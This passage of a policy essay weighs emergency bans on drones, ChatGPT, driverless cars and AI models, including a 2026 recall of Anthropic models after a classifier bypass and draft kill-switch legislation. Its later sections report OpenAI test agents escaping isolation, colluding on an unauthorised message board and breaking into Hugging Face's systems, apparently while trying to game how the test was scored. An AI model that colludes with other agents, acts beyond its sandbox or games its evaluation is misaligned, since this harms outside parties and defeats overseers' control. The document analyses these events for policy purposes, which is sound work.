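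None of these was a large airliner near a major airport, the case that most worried politicians. Helicopters are at greater risk because they fly low, their rotors are easily damaged and their windscreens break at lower impact speeds. Air ambulances also land at crashes and fires, where people like to fly drones. Yet in 2019, after Britain had widened the drone restriction zones around its airports, it had none around the places where emergency helicopters land. The committee asked the government to create temporary zones there.

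### New Jersey and Denmark

In November 2024 people in New Jersey began reporting mysterious drones at night. The FBI received more than 5,000 tips within a few weeks and judged about 100 worth following up. In December federal agencies concluded that people had seen legal drones, ordinary planes, helicopters and stars. The FAA still banned drones for about a month over 22 places in the state, mostly around power stations and similar sites. The ban was small and temporary, and it may have reduced sightings, but officials had just said they had found no danger, so it is hard to see how it made anyone safer. The scare itself may have been more dangerous than the drones. The FBI warned that people were pointing lasers, which can blind pilots, at aircraft they thought were drones.

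State and local police had complained that they had no legal power to stop a suspicious drone. Congress gave them some a year later in a defence law, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The new powers at least address a frequent problem. CSIS reports that the National Football League counted more than 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near its stadiums in the 2023 season, up from about a dozen in 2017.

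Denmark had more reason for alarm. In September 2025 drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for about four hours, and more sightings followed near smaller airports and military bases. The prime minister suspected Russia, which denied involvement, and European leaders were due in the city the following week. The government banned all civilian drone flights for five days, with exceptions for police and emergency services. The transport minister said the ban would stop people from confusing hostile drones with legal ones.

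The Danish ban grounded hobbyists and photographers, so any drone still in the sky warranted a police response. That made the ban useful even though a spy would ignore it, just as an attacker at Gatwick would have ignored a wider exclusion zone. It suited its purpose even if many of the earlier sightings were mistakes, and it ended when the summit did. Commercial operators lost a week's work, and would have lost much more if the government had kept renewing the ban.

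### Restrictions on foreign-made drones

The United States restricts foreign drones for a different reason. Officials worry that Chinese manufacturers could send pictures and locations to their government, or disable drones that American police and farmers rely on. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission stopped authorising new foreign-made models, with some later exemptions, although shops could still sell models it had already approved. This does nothing to prevent collisions, since a Chinese drone does no more damage to an aircraft than an American one. The policy should be judged by how much spying or sabotage it prevents, and near misses with aircraft are not evidence for it.

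Security rules can make drones less safe if the replacements are worse. After Florida stopped its public agencies from using Chinese drones, an Orlando police sergeant told state senators that the approved replacements had failed five times in eighteen months, while the department's Chinese drones had not failed in five years. That is one department's experience, but a security review could easily leave out this kind of risk.

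### Flying beyond the operator's sight

Since 2016 the FAA has required most commercial operators to keep their drones in sight unless they get a waiver. This stops a single pilot from inspecting a long power line or carrying medicine to a cut-off town. After Hurricane Helene washed out roads in North Carolina in September 2024, emergency workers used drones to look for survivors and passable routes, but CSIS says the rule hampered many of the most valuable flights. The FAA can grant waivers quickly in emergencies, so the rule did not stop all of them. Some companies started abroad instead, such as Zipline, which has flown blood to Rwandan hospitals since 2016.

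The FAA convened a committee on a general rule in 2021. In 2024 Congress gave the agency four months to propose one, but the agency took almost fifteen. In June 2025, two months before the proposal appeared, President Trump ordered the agency to issue the final rule by February 1, 2026. The agency missed that deadline too.

DroneXL (2026) blames the latest delay on a dispute over who gives way. Drones must currently always yield to crewed aircraft, but under the proposal a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would sometimes have to yield to the drone. Private pilots object that many old planes can't easily carry broadcasting equipment, and that newcomers should be responsible for avoiding everyone else. Some drone makers answer that detecting a silent aircraft is technically too hard to require.

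The line-of-sight rule addresses a real cause of collisions, unlike the registration requirement. In New York and Los Angeles, the operators hit aircraft after losing sight of their drones. But a trained company with good sensors is much safer than a hobbyist who has flown too far, and after ten years it is difficult to justify a rule that treats them alike unless the company gets a waiver.

More delay alone won't fix another fault in the proposal. Only in the busiest airspace and over the most crowded areas would drones have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position. CSIS points out that the number of people below affects how much harm a falling drone does but is a poor guide to its chance of hitting a plane. Crop dusters, for example, fly low over empty fields. CSIS would instead require detection wherever a drone is likely to meet aircraft that aren't broadcasting, which would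 protect crop dusters and let some drones fly over cities without an expensive sensor.

Congress set a deadline of December 7, 2026 for the final rule. On December 3, the rule was still under White House review, which had begun on July 10, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

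## Bans on ChatGPT and suspensions of driverless cars

Denmark's losses from grounding its drones for five days are hard to estimate. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is easier to study. It began without warning, lasted four weeks and applied only in Italy, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours, though they disagree about the results. Halting driverless cars leads to more crashes, because passengers who can't take one usually ride with a human driver instead.

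### Why Italy blocked ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It also affected subscribers' payment information, according to Otto Schmidt's *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA* (2023). OpenAI fixed the bug, but ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered the company to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI then blocked its Italian users.

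The regulator gave four reasons for the order, as Liguori and Foco explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (2023). OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, it had no proper legal basis for training its models on that data, ChatGPT gave out inaccurate information about people, and nothing stopped children under 13 from signing up. Fixing these problems would not prevent another leak, so the leak probably just drew the regulator's attention to practices it would have objected to anyway. Because the order was based on privacy and the protection of children rather than the prevention of accidents, the ban is evidence of what is lost when an AI system is suddenly switched off, but not of whether doing so prevents accidents.

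The Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement from April 12, gave OpenAI until the end of the month to publish a clear notice about its use of data, let people object to that use, let them correct or erase false statements about themselves, and ask users their age. The company had until September to add a real age check. The ban ended on April 28, after OpenAI met many of the Garante's objections, and the company made the changes across Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

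The Garante might have got the same changes without a ban. European law lets a regulator order a company to change its practices, and the Garante did so in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). An order in March with a deadline would have spared Italian users the four weeks without ChatGPT, though OpenAI might have moved more slowly with its Italian service still running. *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023) quotes the accounting professor Jeremy Bertomeu, who complains that the Garante consulted neither the people affected nor elected officials. His complaint would be unfair in an emergency, but OpenAI had already fixed the leak, and the other practices had been going on for months.

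The Garante's investigation led to a €15 million fine in late 2024, which a court in Rome annulled in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). The court found that the Garante had lost the power to fine OpenAI in February 2024, when Ireland's regulator took the lead on the company for the whole EU because OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary. The judge considered only this objection, one of ten that OpenAI raised, so the ruling leaves open whether OpenAI broke privacy law. The ruling also doesn't make the 2023 ban unlawful, because OpenAI had no recognised European base at the time and any national regulator could act.

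### What four weeks without ChatGPT cost

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) published the first estimate, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, while the ban was still in force. They followed 8,193 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared those in Italy with those in Austria and France. On the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were about 50 percent less likely to publish a release, a version of a program that others can download and use. The effect then disappeared. Meanwhile, Italians searched Google far more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country. Over the week, use of hard-to-block connections to Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably spent the two days finding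 a way around the block.

The 50 percent fall was from a low base, since only about 2.4 percent of these users published a release on a normal day. Broader measures of their work did not change significantly, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

A year later the same two economists replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which studied more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and found no overall effect of the ban on output. Less experienced programmers became about 2 percentage points more likely to do productive work on a given day, from a base of 23 percent, and project owners accepted more of their changes. Experienced programmers resolved slightly fewer reported problems. Beginners may have improved because ChatGPT had been giving them wrong answers they couldn't recognise, or because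 it had been distracting them.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found nearly the reverse. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks and counted new projects, changes to code and proposed changes.

| | Compared with | Days of the ban covered | All users | Newer users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023** | Austria, France | First two working days | Releases halved, but only among users with an organisation | No significant fall |
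| **Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024** | Austria, France, Spain | First four working days | No effect on output | More output, of higher quality |
| **Bonabi and colleagues, 2025** | France, Portugal | All four weeks | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues say that four days are too few to see the effect on software, which people write over weeks. But their own weekly figures show Italian output about 8 percent lower in the first week of the ban, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no fall. Bonabi and colleagues also define beginners more narrowly, as the newest quarter of accounts rather than roughly the newest half. That might change the size of the effect, but it doesn't obviously explain why beginners did worse in one study and better in the other.

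Even the larger estimate, a 6.4 percent loss of output for four weeks, amounts to only about half a percent of a year's work. That estimate covers just publicly shared code. Programmers rely on AI far more in 2026, so the same ban would reduce output more now.

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian companies with more exposure to the technology underperformed the others by around 9 percent during the ban. Four weeks' use of a chatbot can't have been worth that much, so shareholders must have feared lasting restrictions or been reacting to something else. A later paper by the same four researchers, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), has a more believable result. It found that Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same company, and that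 forecasts became less accurate.

The ban was also unpopular on the social network X. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (Bolici, Varone and Diana, 2024) analysed 15,005 posts in Italian and found that most people who expressed a view disliked it. People who post about ChatGPT are more likely than other Italians to use it, so the posts are a poor guide to national opinion. The fastest-rising searches related to ChatGPT were mostly for VPNs, and one was for an imitation called PizzaGPT.

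### Whether Cruise lost its permits for the crash

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her in front of a driverless taxi. The taxi, owned by General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, braked but hit her too. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about twenty feet. She survived with severe injuries, and the human driver fled.

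Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had meant to show all of it but that a poor internet connection had interfered at some meetings with officials. Staff had also left officials to notice the dragging for themselves instead of mentioning it. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full video on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, though the company could still test them with a person behind the wheel.

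The DMV said it suspended Cruise because the cars were unsafe and because the company had misrepresented their safety. The crash alone might have justified a suspension. An attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and not driven on, and Cruise recalled 950 cars that November to change the software. In August, the DMV had also told Cruise to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire engine. But a suspension for the dragging alone could have ended once the new software passed its tests. The fines that followed all concerned Cruise's reporting. Cruise paid $112,500 to the state's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 in a settlement with federal prosecutors, in which it admitted filing a false report.

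Concealment is also a safety problem because regulators learn about most faults in driverless cars from the companies that run them. If a company leaves out the worst part of one crash, officials have reason to doubt its other reports and should raise their estimate of the danger, even if the crash itself was a freak accident. The suspension looks justified on those grounds. It was also narrow, since California let Cruise's main rival, Waymo, keep carrying passengers in the same city.

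Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations in every state, although only California had told it to. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it cut about a quarter of its staff. A year later, in December 2024, GM stopped funding driverless taxis, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. Before the crash, Cruise had already been losing billions of dollars a year, so GM might have given up anyway, but a year without driverless passengers probably hurt Cruise's chances.

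### Why California barred Waymo from freeways

On November 11, 2026, the DMV barred Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, from running driverless cars on California's freeways. It called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to get past police holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Similar incidents in May had already led to one restriction and a round of repairs, but the DMV said the problem had persisted, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

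The California DMV's freeway order applies only in California. It covers both Waymo's passenger service and its driverless tests, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo chose to stop freeway rides elsewhere too, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). Its cars can still carry passengers on ordinary streets. They can also keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist on board, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026).

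This order is much better targeted than Italy's. It stops the kind of driving that went wrong, lets Waymo test a repair, and ends when the company shows that the repair works. Waymo says nobody was hurt, but a road crew inside a closure has no protection from a car that drives past the cones, so these near misses are an important warning. The repairs in May failed, so the DMV has good reason to want proof this time. But the order has no end date, so it could outlast the problem if the DMV is slow to check the repair.

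### How safe Waymo's cars are

The bar on Waymo's cars could lead to more injuries if they are safer than the drivers who replace them. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to the November 2026 *Fortune* article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

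Waymo made this comparison itself and has an interest in the result. Outsiders can check part of it, because American companies must report driverless crashes to the federal government. It is harder to estimate how often human drivers would have crashed on the same streets, since people don't report many minor crashes. Insurance claims avoid some of that difficulty. In 2024 the insurer Swiss Re studied 25 million of Waymo's miles and found 92 percent fewer injury claims than for human drivers, but Waymo staff helped write the study. Also in 2024, Abdel-Aty and Ding, engineers at the University of Central Florida, compared some 2,100 crashes of automated cars with 35,000 of human-driven ones, without help from Waymo staff. They found the automated cars safer in most situations but less safe when turning and at dawn or dusk. Their data included older cars from several companies, often with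 a person supervising, so the findings are only a rough check on Waymo's current cars.

The evidence on deaths is weaker because deaths are rare. RAND, an American research institute, calculated in 2016 that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. Waymo has driven about that far, but its cars have been involved in a few fatal crashes. In one, in January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo's car was not to blame. There have been too few such crashes to compare Waymo's death rate reliably with that of human drivers.

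The 270 million miles don't settle the argument about freeways either. Most of them must have been on city streets, because Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025. Suppose Waymo's safety advantage is the same on freeways, human drivers have one injury crash there every million miles, and the ban shifts a million miles a month from Waymo to human drivers. The ban would then add about ten injury crashes a year. The DMV should accept those crashes only if it expects Waymo's cars to do more harm than that in work zones. It might well expect this after two failures in six months, but a car that handles construction zones badly can still be safer overall.

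### What waiting for safer cars would cost

Longer delays could cost many more lives. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *The Enemy of Good*, a report for RAND, asked what would happen if regulators kept driverless cars off the market until they were nearly perfect. Their model tracks American road deaths under different assumptions about how fast people adopt the cars, how fast the cars improve, how much people drive and whether ordinary cars become safer too. They ran it for 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two:

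| | Sell them when slightly safer | Wait until nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| **First sold** | 2020 | 2040 |
| **Safer than human drivers at first** | 10% | About 90% |
| **About 90% safer by** | 2035 | 2040 |
| **Time until they drive 80% of miles** | 40 years | 30 years |
| **Lives saved by 2070** | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting costs 520,000 lives in this example, even though people adopt the better cars faster. In none of the 500 futures did waiting save more lives in the long run. (Kalra's spouse was running a company that develops driverless vehicles at the time. RAND disclosed this and said that it had no influence on the report.)

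The size of the loss depends on the model's assumption that the cars improve mostly by driving, which means a rule that keeps them off the road also keeps them dangerous for longer. Kalra and Groves thought it implausible that the cars would improve quickly without widespread use, but if Waymo's figures are right, something close to that has happened. Waymo's 270 million miles are less than a hundredth of one percent of what Americans drive in a year. A strict standard might then delay the cars by a few years instead of twenty and cause far fewer deaths.

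The looser standard would also be hard to enforce. A company would need roughly 20 billion miles of driving to show from deaths alone that a car is 10 percent safer than a human driver. A regulator would have to rely on injuries or minor crashes instead, and hope that deaths follow the same pattern.

Kalra herself raised another objection, warning that a backlash after one crash "could grind the industry to a halt" and cost more lives than waiting would. She thought the best policy probably lay somewhere between early sales and waiting. Suppose early sales carry some chance of a disaster that ends driverless cars for good before they have saved anybody, while waiting carries none. Early sales still save more lives on average unless that chance is above 47 percent, because 53 percent of the 1.1 million lives they would otherwise save is about 580,000, the number saved by waiting. If the gap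 between the policies is smaller, as Waymo's progress suggests, a much smaller chance of disaster would favour waiting.

So far the backlash has hit individual companies rather than the whole industry. Uber gave up its driverless cars two years after one killed a woman in Arizona in 2018, and GM gave up on Cruise after a crash. Waymo kept expanding after both, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week. But each of those crashes involved a single victim. A faulty software update that made hundreds of cars crash on the same afternoon would test the public's patience much more.

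## How governments answered the AI incidents of 2026

California's Department of Motor Vehicles could bar Waymo from freeways because it already licensed the company's cars. No American agency licensed AI models in June 2026, so when officials in Washington decided within a day or so that they wanted two models off the market, they used export law. Both models were offline by about ten that night. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers, and by early December Congress had passed no law in response.

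### Eighteen days without Fable

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which is extremely good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Mythos 5 has few safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who defend important systems. Anyone could use Fable 5, but smaller AI systems called classifiers watched its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The danger Fable 5 posed to the public therefore depended on how well the classifiers worked.

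Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of them. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials on a call about another matter, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials sent him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's leading models, not just Anthropic's. At least five other companies called officials that night and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

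By Anthropic's account, officials gave it ninety minutes to take both models down at about 1 p.m. on June 12, but it didn't do so. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were American, so it switched both models off for everyone.

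On June 26 Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again. On June 30 he withdrew the controls entirely, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The government's case

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that they acted "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks added that Anthropic had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon. This is a fair point, because if Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic said, a way past Fable's safeguards could give anyone with an account a weapon.

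Officials also thought Anthropic had been warned. Ten days before the order, Trump set up a voluntary scheme under which developers show the government new models up to thirty days before releasing them. Several people told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that officials had made clear that Fable would be the scheme's first test. A senior official quoted in the article blamed the company's "recklessness" for the export controls.

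Officials also had an older worry, about who could use Mythos. Anthropic had released an earlier version of the model to selected organisations in April, and the government later approved a list of 111 more. Anthropic then added about fifty, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Albergotti (2026) reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Officials who believed this had reason to doubt that Anthropic knew who was using its most dangerous model, regardless of what Amazon had found in Fable.

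In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk, and that CAISI, the department's testing centre, does such work.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic disputes nearly all of this account. People close to the company told reporters that it had notified the government of the launch several times without hearing an objection, that the June 12 call included no details of the threat, and that nobody refused to fix anything. A spokesperson said officials never raised Chinese access in the talks about the bypass. A person close to Anthropic said it had cut off a telecoms company at the government's request. SK Telecom, which some reports named as that company, denied any link with China.

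Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, because this wide safety margin makes it less likely that a harmful one gets through. Someone who gets past the classifiers may therefore have got answers only to harmless requests within that margin. Anthropic distinguishes this kind of minor bypass from a narrow harmful one, which unlocks a particular dangerous ability, and a universal one, which unlocks a whole class of them. It considers Amazon's finding a minor bypass. No tester had found a universal bypass by the time the controls ended.

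In Amazon's tests, Fable had found several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same problems to weaker models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

Anthropic was losing business every day, so its tests deserve some suspicion. But they would be easy to repeat, since the weaker models are on sale and the government has Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, an outside expert who read that report, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with it, though Anthropic had shown it to her. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's original safeguards and the repaired ones and agreed that they were extremely strong.

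If the tests are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Restricting Fable could prevent only the harm that attackers couldn't do with other models, and a hacker who lost access on June 12 could have done the same work that evening with GPT-5.5.

### Export law without an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies his two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers goods that might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

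Neither ground fits the order well. The second concerns named countries, but the order covered Canadians too. The department had never before controlled a model itself, as opposed to its weights (the numbers needed to run a copy). It had also told companies in three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a user who types a question and gets an answer never sees the weights or the code, so Anthropic has released nothing.

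The government could reply that a rival can copy a model by training another one on its answers. But existing rules don't treat showing a foreigner a finished program as an export, even though an engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. Export law covers information needed to build or use a controlled item, and he thinks a model's answer that helps someone mount a cyberattack could arguably qualify. But he also points out that the House passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the law already covered it.

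Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down. Lutnick withdrew it a week later.

### What changed before the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests from ordinary programmers more often. It is hard to see how this improved safety, because Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which is one of the models that could write the same exploit.

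The government probably got more from Anthropic's promises to give officials earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious bypasses, and set aside staff and computing power for government tests. Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to rate how serious a bypass is. The draft would score each bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's finding would have scored very low on the first measure. Nobody had such a scale on June 12, so the two sides spent the afternoon arguing over whether the bypass was "serious".

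The government still has some control. In the letter ending the restrictions, Lutnick reserved the right to restore them if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. A few days earlier, OpenAI had announced that it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. No law required OpenAI to do so, which is what Leicht meant when he predicted that developers would start asking first.

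### Was the recall an overreaction?

If the bypass was the reason for the order, the order was poorly targeted. Amazon's finding concerned Fable's safeguards, while Mythos 5 had few safeguards to bypass and few users. Nationality is also a poor test of who will misuse a hacking tool, since an American criminal can use a bypass as easily as a Russian one. Anthropic already blocked users in China. Officials seem to have used nationality because export law classifies people that way.

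The half of the order covering Mythos makes more sense if the government was worried about who had access to it. The government also restored Mythos first, to organisations it had chosen, even though it was the less protected model. This fits a concern about access, but that concern gave the government little reason to take Fable away from the public as well.

The order was also too broad. It barred some of the engineers who might have repaired the safeguards and cut off allied governments, many of which had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Defenders lost their best model while attackers could switch to others, and any hole defenders would have patched in those weeks counts as a substitution risk. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which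 no developer knows how to build. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that such a standard may be incompatible with having useful frontier models. The order of June 26 shows that a narrower one was possible. On June 12 Lutnick could have limited Mythos to approved organisations and asked for a few days' pause on Fable.

The length of the shutdown is the most interesting test of the government's response, because the evidence changed so fast. Suppose the shutdown cost Anthropic and its users $20 million a day, and a serious hole in the safeguards would let attackers do $2 billion of damage a day. Officials should then have kept the models off as long as they thought the chance of a serious hole was above 1 percent. On Friday afternoon, with six companies on the phone and no time to test anything, a careful official could easily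 have thought the chance was that high. But Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, and testing whether a weaker model can do the same thing takes only hours. The estimate should have fallen a long way within a week, but Fable stayed off for another eleven days.

Pausing Fable for a weekend was defensible, but the order Lutnick signed was too broad and, on the public evidence, lasted too long.

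Secret evidence could change that verdict. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that Lutnick gave no reason in his letter, and the government has not published the evaluation that Kessler mentioned or its grounds for suspecting a Chinese group. An earlier dispute affects how far to trust such evidence. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the export order. Sacks denied any connection between the dispute and the order, but Senator Warner, quoted by CyberScoop, asked whether national security was really the motive. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reported that a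 federal judge ruled against the Pentagon in August. That ruling concerned different measures by a different department, but it is a reason not to take undisclosed evidence about Anthropic on trust. The limits on GPT-5.6 are some evidence in the government's favour, because OpenAI was on good terms with the administration and had to wait too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped and got into Hugging Face's internal systems.

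The agents (copies of a model, each working on its own task) were probably trying to do well on the test. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI would score it, whereas early reports had said they were looking for the answers. METR found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, though OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from each other. About 700 joined the attack.

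The direct harm was small. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign that they had altered the models and datasets it offers to the public. It fixed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. Because the attack had run over a weekend, the company also changed its alerts to reach someone within minutes on any day.

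The signal value was much higher than in June, when Amazon's researchers got a model to do something that weaker models could also do. This time, hundreds of OpenAI's models worked together to attack an outside company that nobody had told them to target. A target such as a hospital or a power company might have suffered badly.

An emergency order would not have helped, because Hugging Face had already removed OpenAI's models from its systems by the time OpenAI identified them as the attackers. The useful response was a rule about how companies run such tests.

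### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, announced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission. The posted draft is dated July 13. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* notes that this was three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack and eight before OpenAI admitted its part. Klonick and others took the bill for a reaction to the break-in, but the June recall is a more likely prompt. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the sponsors complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". Like Kefauver before the thalidomide story, they already had a bill when a more compelling case for it emerged.

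The text of U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is fairly short. Its main terms are these:

| | Terms in the draft of July 13 |
|---|---|
| **Systems covered** | Developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at cloud prices |
| **Companies covered** | Run such a system, offer it to others online, and took in at least $500 million from it the year before |
| **Standing duties** | Be able to stop the system and cut off its users; report a covered incident within 15 days |
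| **Covered incidents** | The system resists a lawful shutdown; it hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring; its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage; or it enters a "loss-of-control scenario" |
| **Emergency power** | After such an incident, the homeland security secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown |
| **Fines** | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

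Only a handful of companies would qualify, and the standing duty would be a small burden for them. Anthropic showed in June that it could switch off two models within five hours of getting a letter. The bill would also give a company more protection than Anthropic had. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, though it would have to obey in the meantime.

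Each of the bill's four kinds of incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the definition of a loss-of-control scenario repeats the phrase. OpenAI's models were in a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. On the plainest reading, the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the attack or let the government issue any orders in response.

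The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing "in a controlled environment", and an environment is no longer controlled once the models have left it. Government lawyers could therefore argue that whatever the models did on Hugging Face's machines happened outside the test, so the exemption doesn't cover it. OpenAI's lawyers would answer that the exemption also covers "other structured testing", which the draft doesn't define, and that the whole episode was one test that went wrong. Adding a sentence that ends the exemption as soon as a system acts on computers outside the test would settle the matter and still leave researchers free to make models misbehave inside the test.

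The bill would probably not have covered the June case either. The secretary could give an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred, and a person getting past Fable's safeguards is not one of the four kinds of incident. Amazon was testing Fable, too. Yet the sponsors promised in their announcement that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents".

In another respect, the definition is too wide. Under it, a system enters a loss-of-control scenario whenever it pursues a goal, however trivial, that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, that includes a coding assistant that deletes a failing test to make its work look finished. Companies would have to report such incidents within fifteen days, and the homeland security secretary would have to pick out the important ones.

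### What became law and what didn't

The AI Kill Switch Act had not become law by early December, and if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Other proposals went much further, including Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence. Such a ban is close to the outcome that Yudkowsky and Soares hoped a minor disaster might bring, but it would not have stopped the July break-in, because the models that got into Hugging Face were nowhere near superintelligent.

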